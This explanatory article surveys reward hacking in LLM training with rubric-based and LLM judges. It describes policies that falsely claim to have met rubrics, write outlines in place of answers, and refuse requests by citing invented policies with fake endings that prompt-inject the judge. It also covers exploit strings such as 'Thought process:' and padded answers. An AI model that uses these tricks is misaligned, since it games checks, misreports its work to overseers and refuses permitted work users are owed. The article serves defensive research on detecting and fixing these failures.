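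One question required deriving a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a constraint on spacing. The model that had imitated complete answers wrote that its response contained the derivation, ran to at least 7,000 words and met the rubric. The judge gave this response a perfect 1.0. The other model wrote out formulas and got 0.648. If both responses had been in the same GRPO group, training would have favored the one that only claimed to contain the derivation.

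After 600 training steps, the researchers searched for keywords and phrases typical of these claims. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with a stricter prompt. The prompt instructed the judge not to give credit for a mere claim of correctness or compliance, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

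| Preparation before rubric training | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matching next-token probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Most of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts. Regrading alone lowered the first model's score to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it only slightly further, to 0.404. So Qwen3-32B could recognize most of the unsupported claims when prompted to look for them. The original prompt required only a true or false verdict on each criterion, without explanations. The stricter prompt included both a warning about claims and a requirement to quote evidence, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

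The judge regraded only flagged responses, which made up just 1.7% of the second model's answers, so that model's average could hardly have changed. Its stable score therefore doesn't show that the judge grades honest answers fairly under the stricter prompt. The size of the first model's drop also may not generalize. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every response to held-out questions under a similar evidence rule, and the 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.815 and 0.829 in science, a much smaller gap.

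That version of the rule has useful safeguards. GPT-4o-mini gives two verdicts on each criterion, an ordinary one and one that ignores text aimed at the grader. It must copy quotations exactly and give their line numbers so a script can check them. The prompt also instructs it not to let a self-praising sentence cancel real evidence elsewhere in the response, whereas in *AdvancedIF* one such sentence could remove the whole reward. Fan and Yoon use a simpler prompt that tells the judge to treat all inputs as data and give specific evidence for each verdict.

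In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's claims of compliance may have come from its teacher. The teacher was told to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, so its answers might have contained such claims alongside real content. The model could have learned them by imitation, and reinforcement learning could then have made them more common.

In another run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer and didn't mention maximizing the score. The model prepared this way developed a different problem. It increasingly wrote outlines that told the reader what to discuss. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to give an explanation and a quantitative example but gave neither. The judge awarded this response 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a simple rule for detecting outlines flagged 42.6% of the responses,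 and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Training alone is unlikely to correct these habits once they are widespread. After 600 steps of the first run, all eight responses got full credit in 41.2% of the groups, so in those groups a real derivation earned no more reward than one that was only claimed.

The researchers used the stricter prompt to score responses, not to train the policy, so it hasn't been tested against a policy trained to maximize its scores. Such a policy might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote but don't answer the question.

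### Invented policies and false endings

The most elaborate example comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether a judge that reasons before scoring is better for training than one that scores immediately.

OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to be judges from those scores. It was also the reference judge for the finished policies. Judges without reasoning learned only the scores. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, then trained with GRPO to match the scores more closely.

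The judges' prompt already included defenses, which the researchers had added after policies in preliminary experiments tried to manipulate the judge. Markers enclosed the response, and the prompt instructed the judge to treat everything between them as the response and to rate any response crafted to get a high score as very poor.

They then trained three policies, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score, Σ x·p(x), where p(x) is the probability the judge gave to score x. Text could therefore earn slightly more reward by raising the probability of a high score, even if the judge's most likely score stayed the same.

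Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell sharply. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters got increasingly high scores from gpt-oss-120b too. These scores improved slowly until some point between 700 and 1,000 steps, and then much faster.

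The responses showed that the reasoning judges had not solved the problem, although the scores alone suggested that they had. The Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge used the same strategy in more than 100 examples that the researchers inspected. It first refused the request, saying that a policy forbade it. It then wrote a marker to suggest that its response had ended, and praised the refusal. Finally, it invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for, and praised the refusal again.

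In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, citing an invented policy against writing text, including essays about habits. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the response a 9. In its reasoning, it treated the policy as real, called the refusal correct and concluded, "There's no adversarial content."

The false ending probably matters because a judge that treats the response as over can take the invented policy as background from the developer. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text it was only meant to read for instructions or trusted information. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to resist such attacks.

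The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark that compares each response with another model's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's 250 creative-writing prompts, even though it was a small model that refused to write. Gemini 2.5, a leading model at the time, scored 85.2%, and o3 scored 92.4%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the 500 harder prompts, which are mostly technical. The policies that started from the two Qwen models didn't reach the same level, so the starting model seems to matter too.

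A variant of the experiment, in which the training judge compared two responses at a time, produced high scores on both sets. The Llama policy learned to invent requirements instead of policies. It wrote false endings, added specific demands that its own response met, and repeatedly praised that response. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the demands as the user's own, which put the competing response at a disadvantage because its author had never seen them. The Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Its score on the harder prompts was high even though the benchmark tells the judge to write its own answer there before comparing the others.

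### Fixes that failed

Liu and colleagues tried several changes to the judges and the training:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger judges without reasoning, up to 14 billion parameters | The score from gpt-oss-120b generally peaked higher and later, but still fell |
| Rubrics for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b | The 14-billion-parameter judge became more accurate, but policies still exploited it |
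| A KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, at four strengths | Similar reward hacking at every strength |
| Reasoning judges that hadn't imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | Policies scored highly only with their training judge |
| Rewritten prompts for gpt-oss-120b, including rules against this strategy | It still failed to detect the strategy |

Only the last of these was a direct test against the refusals. The researchers tried the rubrics and the KL penalty with a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason, so the results don't show whether either would have stopped the refusals under a reasoning judge. Both failed to prevent reward hacking in this easier case, where the reference judge could still detect it.

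The rubric result shows that a judge's accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well it works in training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the rubrics raised the fine-tuned judge's score from 87.8 to 89.7. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, slightly lower than the fine-tuned judge without rubrics. Yet when gpt-oss-120b graded the policies trained with the two judges, their scores were at opposite extremes.

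Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning before giving a score. Policies trained with the briefest judge hacked it most severely, and gpt-oss-120b gave its highest ratings to policies trained with the judge that reasoned longest. The researchers conclude that a judge needs both enough reasoning and access to the stronger judge's thinking.

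Another possible explanation for the results is that a judge trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the copy also learns to fool the original. Judges without that training have different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b can detect answers that exploit them. If so, imitating the reference judge made the hacking harder to detect without making it less likely. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it shows that a reference judge can be wrong in the same way as the judge it is checking.

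### Why two criteria may have been enough elsewhere

In *AdvancedIF*, two extra criteria and a better judge apparently ended the self-praise, while much more effort in the other set-up failed to stop the invented policies. No experiment compares the two set-ups directly, but several differences between them could explain the different results.

The source of the judges' training labels is probably one of them. The *AdvancedIF* judge learned from human experts, who are unlikely to mistake a made-up policy for a real one. The judges in the other study learned from gpt-oss-120b, which made that mistake even with a warning in its prompt.

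It may also matter whether the judge checks specific criteria or gives one overall score. A judge checking whether a response recommends five to eight hikes has little reason to accept a refusal. To give an overall score, it must also decide whether the model should have answered at all, and an invented policy gives it a reason to decide that the model shouldn't have. The rubrics that Liu and colleagues tested didn't remove this problem, because the judge still gave a single score and used the rubric only as guidance. Requiring the judge to quote the response for every content criterion might work better, since a refusal contains none of that content, but neither study tried it.

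The rules were also worded differently. A judge can find "very verbose self-evaluation" in the text of a response, but to decide whether a response was crafted to get a high score, it has to infer the response's purpose, which a convincing fake policy hides. More specific wording can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-120b still failed after the researchers rewrote its prompt to describe the strategy. By then, however, the model being trained had already perfected that strategy. In *AdvancedIF*, the criteria were part of the reward, so the model lost points for self-praise while it was still learning.

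*AdvancedIF* doesn't report how long its policies trained. If Liu and colleagues had stopped after 600 steps, they would probably have seen only slow, ordinary-looking progress and might never have found the refusals.

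## Empty answers and rewarded formats

A response can earn undeserved credit without making any claim about itself. Judges sometimes accept responses with no content, such as a lone colon, and sometimes give a real answer extra credit for its length, headings or layout. These cases need different remedies because a short program can reject a lone colon but can't determine whether a fifth heading helps the reader.

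### The judge that accepted "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case of empty answers in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question with a reference answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the rest of its answers were similar openers. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

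To see how common the weakness was, the researchers gave a range of judges ten fixed strings as answers to questions from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. Four of the strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the strings answers any of the questions, so every acceptance is a false positive.

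| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 such strings on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from 2026, and it accepted essentially one. But one may be enough for the policy to learn the exploit if it already writes that string occasionally.

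A 72-billion-parameter model accepts a colon as an answer more readily than a 7-billion-parameter one, which seems odd. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. They occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this.

### Repairing the judge

If that explanation is right, a judge that isn't given the question should be harder to fool. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH benchmark. On NaturalReasoning, whose questions are open-ended, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The researchers recommend removing the question for mathematics, but warn that a judge often needs it to tell whether two open-ended answers are equivalent.

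Asking the judge to reason was less reliable. The researchers had four judges reason before each verdict, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Llama-3-8B's rate on competition maths fell from 82% to about 8%. The test both changed the prompt and added voting, so it doesn't show which one mattered. Voting alone can't correct a mistake that a judge usually makes. If each verdict has a 70% chance of accepting a string, and the verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts it 84% of the time.

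The most effective fix was to retrain the judge. The researchers started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a yes/no label from Qwen2.5-72B. They randomly selected 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical fragment contains only a statement that the solver needs to find the median and the average. They labelled all 20,000 fragments "no", checked that none of the ten test strings was among them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined 180,000 examples.

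The smaller retrained judge accepted the test strings 0.1% of the time on average and never more than 2.9% on any benchmark. The larger one averaged 0.8%. A judge that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the smaller judge, but trained on only the original 160,000 examples, averaged 1.1%, with a maximum of 11.5%. Ordinary grading examples therefore probably account for most of the improvement, even though their labels came from a judge that was easy to fool. Adding the fragments removed most of the remaining errors and barely reduced agreement with human verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.90 with the fragments and 0.91 without.

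Banning the ten strings wouldn't have worked as well as retraining the judges. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the known openers, and GPT-4o accepted one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the GSM8K problems. Judges retrained to reject unfinished solutions also learned to reject bare punctuation. But the tests used only fixed strings, and a policy training against a retrained judge could still find other answers that it wrongly accepts.

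### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Fine-tuning can also make a judge more vulnerable. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how well ordinary programs check maths answers. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unfamiliar format. The researchers therefore had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recheck only the answers the program rejected. The policy trained this way averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for one trained with the program alone.

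They then fine-tuned the small model to grade better. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o, the reference judge, found fewer correct answers. The policy had learned to write a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The original model did not have this problem in the same set-up.

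The original model could still be fooled. The researchers tested both versions on 13 kinds of empty or misleading answer. The original accepted 23.6% of the lone symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish, while the fine-tuned version accepted 29.5% and 10.6%. On average, the fine-tuned judge was better at rejecting gibberish, even though that was one of the two tricks the policy used against it.

An average over a whole category of strings can hide a high acceptance rate for one of them. When Lyu and colleagues tested "{" by itself, the fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%. They also repeated the training comparison on hard problems, after teaching a policy to write such strings occasionally. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

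Huang and colleagues recommend judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, because misleading text can steer the reasoning. One such judge, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of most kinds of empty answer. When they trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. This result seems to conflict with the experiments on invented policies, in which judges that didn't reason were quickly exploited. But those judges rated open-ended writing, while xVerify only compares a short answer with a reference. xVerify also had its own training data, so its resistance may not come from the lack of reasoning.

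Training on a rubric can also lead to empty answers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on HealthBench with a weak judge, LFM2-24B. The average response fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. This judge agreed with stronger judges on only about half of the criteria, so its rewards carried little information. The cause of the collapse is unknown, and the judge may not have been accepting the empty answers. A larger model trained with the same judge still improved on the hard questions.

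Empty answers are easy to catch with code. Lyu and colleagues wrote detectors for their 14 kinds of string. These detectors matched all 6,123 labelled examples and flagged none of 12,500 genuine maths solutions. A sudden drop in average answer length is also a clear warning.

### When length earns the credit

Growth in length is harder to interpret, because a longer answer may be a better one. Plesner and colleagues also trained policies on PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks with rubrics. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, the limit cut off 35% to 96% of responses, depending on the run.

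This happened with every judge the researchers tried on PRBench, so one judge's bias toward long answers can't explain it. Scores also rose. In finance, most policies went from 0.23 to about 0.45 when graded by three stronger judges. But those judges used the same kind of rubric, so they would also have credited any padding that met a criterion. The researchers don't try to separate useful detail from exploitation.

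In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, longer answers met more of the criteria that reward including something, but length was essentially unrelated to meeting the criteria that reward leaving something out. The same policy's answers to HealthBench questions also grew, by a factor of 1.7.

A more direct way to find out what a reward pays for is to edit answers and grade them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this with an untrained model's answers to medical prompts:

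| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

With these incentives, a policy gains far more by adding material than it loses by leaving out the main point. After training on this reward, Qwen3-4B wrote answers about four times as long. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to test whether an answer was appropriate. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria.

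The trained policy answered the one-sentence test prompt "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying a referral in a long text. In another answer, the correct advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters, where a frightened parent might never have reached it.

More text isn't always worse, since the same training method raised the appropriateness score in creative writing by 16 points. The reason isn't clear, but a story may have more room for extra material than an answer about an emergency does.

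### One habit, many prompts

Models readily learn layout, even without a judge. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features of models training on maths problems. The features that grew stronger as the reward rose mostly responded to paragraph breaks, new lines and markdown, the symbols that produce headings and lists. One feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. Early in training, the models mainly got better at presenting answers in a form a program could extract. That is a legitimate gain in maths, where the program has to find the answer before it can check it, but in a rubric, layout can earn points without making the content easier to use.

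The problem gets worse when the same criterion appears in many rubrics. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that large rubric collections contain generic items such as "well-organized". A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that item wherever it appears, whatever the answer says.

Learning to recommend testing a cleaning product on a hidden patch of the rug earns points on a few prompts about stains, whereas learning to write a bulleted summary can earn points on thousands of questions, including ones about rugs and stents. Every group updates the same model, so these small rewards all push it towards writing bulleted summaries.

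Once the habit is common, training also preserves it. Suppose seven of eight answers open with a summary and the eighth, otherwise just as good, doesn't. If the judge gives the point only to the seven, the eighth has an advantage of about −2.5, however little the criterion is worth. If all eight have the summary, nothing pushes the policy to drop it. When Yang and colleagues trained without their remedy, which varies the criteria during training, the answers became repetitive and template-like late in training.

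A rubric writer can avoid some of this by specifying the layout the reader needs. For example, the criterion "Puts the advice to call an ambulance in the first sentence" is harder to satisfy with a stock summary than "well-organized", and it applies only where calling an ambulance is the right advice.

### What length penalties cost

The simplest remedy is to reduce the maximum answer length. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the appropriateness score only from 26.0 to 27.1, still about half that of the untrained model. The shorter answers had less padding, but the reward still depended little on getting the main decision right. Grouping the criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group raised the score more, to 36.8, but those answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

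Penalizing length in the reward can do more harm than good. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) penalized a model's reasoning for length, starting at 8,000 tokens and reducing the reward to zero by 16,000. Rubric training raised the model's CL-bench score from 22.8 to 24.6 without the penalty, but lowered it to 20.9 with the penalty. Leaving a penalty out can also cause problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses grew without limit when the method had no length penalty. Under plain GRPO, which lacked both the penalty and the rubric reward, responses shrank almost to nothing.

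Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, explain one way length adjustments harm training. Suppose three answers have quality rewards of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. The average is 0.76, so training reinforces the first two. If the third answer gets a bonus of 0.10 for being short, its reward becomes 0.80 and the average rises to 0.793. Training now reinforces the worst answer and discourages the second one, even though the second answer's reward hasn't changed.

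A length adjustment can more easily outweigh differences in quality when those differences are small. The researchers applied an existing length adjustment to stored groups of responses. It reversed the sign of 11.7% of the advantages when the rewards were finely graded, but only 0.3% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail. Rubric scores often differ by only a few points within a group, so their advantages are probably vulnerable to reversal too.

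Their alternative calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus to some of them:

new advantage = quality advantage + λ·h

Here h is above zero only for answers that have a positive quality advantage and are shorter than the average length of such answers. It rises to a maximum of 1 as the answer gets shorter. The bonus therefore never causes training to reinforce a below-average answer, and a long, high-quality answer is not penalized for its length. The strength λ is larger when the good answers are close in quality and smaller when they are far apart.

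They compared this new method with two older ones that put length into the reward, using Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash. All three methods made responses about 30% shorter than training on quality alone did. The older methods kept 68% to 76% of the improvement in average benchmark scores, and the new one kept 98% to 102%. Within those averages, scores for following instructions fell by about one point on both models, while creative writing improved.

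The main experiments used a reward model that outputs a single score, not a judge with a rubric. The method also relies on an accurate quality reward. When a judge rates a padded answer above a clear one, the padded answer keeps its full advantage, and the clear one gets no bonus for being short if its score is below average.

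## How these loopholes differ from adversarial examples

A judge that accepts a lone colon as an answer resembles an image classifier that misclassifies a slightly altered photograph as an ostrich. Researchers have studied such classifier errors since 2013, and some of the defences they developed also work on judges. Others don't help, because some failures in rubric training occur without any error by the judge.

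An *adversarial example* is an input chosen to make a model err, often through a change that a person would ignore. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images with "hardly perceptible" changes, and they found such a change for every image they tried. Random changes of the same size do far less harm. In one test, a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after the researchers added so much random noise that people could hardly read them. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero.

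*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how such small changes can matter so much. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, changing every input by a tiny amount ε can change the total by as much as εmn. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, so the total can change a lot even when each change is too small to see.

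Text has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel, so work on language models often uses a broader definition. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls a response adversarial if a reward model scores it highly even though it is poor and unlike the model's training responses. A response that is only a colon fits that definition fairly well. The rug answer with the hot iron doesn't, because it reads like any other answer and the judge grades it correctly.

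| Question | Adversarial example | Loophole that relies on a judge error | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches? | Someone who wants the model to err | The policy's training, which follows any reward | The policy's training, which follows any reward |
| What can the search reach? | Any input the attacker can construct | Text the policy sometimes writes | Text the policy sometimes writes |
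| Would a correct reader of the rubric also give credit? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it work on other judges? | Often on other image classifiers, less often on other reward models | Sometimes | Yes, if they apply the rubric correctly |
| What repairs it? | Retraining the model on such examples, though only partly | A better judge, clearer grading instructions or a filter | A better rubric |

### When the judge makes no mistake

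The third row matters most. Every adversarial example involves a mistake by the model, so a perfect model would have none, whereas even a perfect judge would give the hot-iron answer 14/14. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought of or were prompted to include.

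In the medical and science runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge prevented most of the false credit. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit and calculated the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Even with the strong judge, the panel rated the medical answers worse overall than before training, and more accurate verdicts can't fix whatever part of that decline comes from the criteria.

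The rubric and the judge can also be treated as one model that predicts quality. The hot-iron answer is then an adversarial example, because the combined model overrates it. This view is reasonable for deciding whether to trust a reward, but it's less helpful for repairing one. A developer could retrain the judge to reject answers that recommend a hot iron, but the judge would then apply a requirement that isn't in the rubric, where people could read and revise it. The judge might also start applying it to answers where heat is fine. Adding a criterion to the rubric takes less work and is easier to check.

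Empty answers and planted instructions are much closer to adversarial examples. No careful reader would accept "Thought process:" as the solution to a maths problem, or treat a policy that appears only in the response as a rule from the platform. Both are errors that a better judge could avoid.

These loopholes are still easier for developers to spot than the altered photographs. An altered photograph looks normal, so people can't find it by looking. A lone colon or a refusal that includes praise for the response is obvious to anyone who reads it, because it differs substantially from a good answer and often contains no answer at all.

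### What training can reach

An adversarial search aims for a wrong output, whereas GRPO reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not it exploits a flaw in the reward. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, describe the policy as an adversary that exploits the reward model's weaknesses during training. This describes the effect fairly, but the policy can exploit those weaknesses only with text that it already sometimes writes.

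Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. A search that optimizes the input directly can find them, but GRPO can reinforce only the responses it samples. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step samples 76,800 responses. If the policy opens one response in a thousand with a stock phrase that the judge wrongly accepts, the run will include about 77 such responses even before training makes the phrase more common. A string of ten unrelated tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would appear about once in 10³⁰ responses. The judge may well accept that string, but GRPO will almost certainly never sample it and so can't reinforce it.

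Even simple exploits can be rare at first. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 examples of their 14 kinds of exploit among 174,760 responses from an untrained policy, so they had to teach the policy to write such strings before they could measure how sampling frequency affects exploitation. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, make a similar point about strings that no real policy would write. They found that retraining a judge on more natural failures prevented the collapses that had occurred in half of their maths runs.

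Bukharin and colleagues compared a deliberate search for a reward model's failures with ordinary training, using a larger reward model in place of human judgment. An adversarial policy trained to find these failures succeeded on 99% of the prompts. An ordinary policy trained for three times as long as was useful succeeded on only 8%. Many of its responses were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting.

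A list of everything a judge wrongly accepts can therefore overstate how dangerous the judge will be in training. But samples from the untrained policy can understate the danger, because each update changes what the policy writes next. For example, the untrained Llama model would have been very unlikely to write the elaborate refusals with invented policies by chance. It probably learned their parts gradually, as each one earned a little more reward.

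### Whether an exploit works on other judges

Adversarial images often fool models other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues took a set of digit classifiers, some with different designs, and tested images made for one classifier on another. The second classifier got between 2% and 87% of the images wrong, depending on the pair.

Reward models seem to share fewer weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading ones and found a different flaw in each. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly in some cases and not at all between the two reward models from Nvidia's Nemotron family. However, exploits that depend on meaning can carry over to very different judges. The invented requirements did so when Liu and colleagues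 used GPT-4.1 to evaluate the finished policy.

A rubric gap carries over to every judge that applies the rubric correctly, so a second judge's agreement can't rule one out.

### A test for sorting faults

To find out what went wrong with a suspicious response, a developer can show it to a careful person, then to a stronger judge, and then reword the rubric.

The person should see both the response and the rubric, and decide separately whether the response earns each point as written and whether it is a good answer. If the person awards the points but thinks the answer is bad, the rubric has a gap. If the person refuses a point that the judge awarded, the judge made an error. If several careful people disagree about a point, the criterion is ambiguous.

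The developer then gives the stronger judge the same response and rubric. If it doesn't award a point that the person also withheld, a better training judge should solve the problem. If it awards the point, it has made the same error as the training judge, and the developer can't rely on it to detect this exploit.

Finally, the developer rewords the rubric or the grading instructions and has the judge grade the response again to see whether rewording alone fixes the problem. The table shows the test applied to three earlier cases.

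| Response | Careful person | Stronger judge | After rewording | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug answer with the hot iron | Awards 14/14 but thinks the advice is bad | Awards 14/14 | The score falls | Rubric gap |
| "Thought process:" as a maths answer | Rejects it | Usually rejects it | The judge rejects it | Judge error |
| Refusal that cites an invented policy | Rejects it | Accepts it | The stronger judge still accepts it | Judge error that both judges make |

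For the rug answer, the developer could add the criterion "Recommends applying heat" with a weight of −6. The total weight rises from 14 to 20. The padded answer still has 14 points, so it now scores 14/20, or 0.70. The careful answer gains six points for avoiding heat and scores 17/20, or 0.85. With a weight of −3, the two answers would tie, because the careful one is still missing the three-point patch test.

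The second case shows why the person should go first. Removing the question from the grading prompt stopped Qwen2.5-72B from accepting empty answers to grade-school maths problems, but the original instructions weren't necessarily wrong. A person could follow them without difficulty, and so could a better judge. For example, Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to only 1.5% of their problems. If the developer had reworded the prompt first, the improvement might have looked like evidence of a faulty rubric.

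In the third case, only the human reader gives the right verdict. Without that reader, a developer would have concluded that the policy had become very good at creative writing.

The test requires a reader who knows the subject. A person who doesn't know that heat sets a wine stain would approve the padded answer on both questions. Some responses also have several faults, so it's better to sort them one criterion at a time.

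### What adversarial training can repair

The standard defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, which adds them to the model's training data with the correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a digit classifier, its error rate on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary images improved slightly. But its average confidence on the adversarial images it still misclassified was 81.4%, so low confidence would have been a poor way to detect these errors.

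Bukharin and colleagues applied the idea to reward models. They rewarded an adversary for writing responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second one scored very low. On the three leading reward models, human annotators confirmed 79% to 100% of the failures they checked. To repair smaller reward models of their own, the researchers added about 1,000 of the adversary's responses to the training data, each paired with a better ordinary response, and retrained the models from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

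Policies trained with the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. In the experiment with the simulated human judge, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before it went wrong. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

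The protection is also fairly specific to the type of attack used in training. Tamber and colleagues tested reward models with edits meant to raise a bad response above a good one, and with unrelated sentences inserted into a good response. Training on swapped tokens cut the success rate of such swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%, but it hardly changed how often an inserted sentence raised the score (from 2.3% to 2.0%). Training on inserted sentences lowered that figure to 0.03%, but swaps still succeeded 92.0% of the time. Combining methods lowered both rates, to 64.7% and 0.03%. Even then, replacing words with plausible alternatives worked 97% of the time, although it took more edits. The tests allowed up to 512 edits per response, so these rates apply to a very persistent attacker.

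The combined method also helped in training. An LLM judge preferred the resulting policy in 46.5% of comparisons and a policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 42.5%. The difference is small, but the combined method's policy also drifted less from its starting point.

A related defence leaves the reward model unchanged. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to find a reward model's weaknesses and another to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. Their method then reduces the reward for responses that look exploitative. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, which is encouraging given how poorly protection transferred between kinds of edit.

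Most of this evidence concerns reward models, not judges that apply a rubric. Retraining judges on truncated answers almost entirely stopped them from accepting empty ones, so the approach probably works for judge errors that developers can find and label. There are at least three kinds of loophole that it can't fix.

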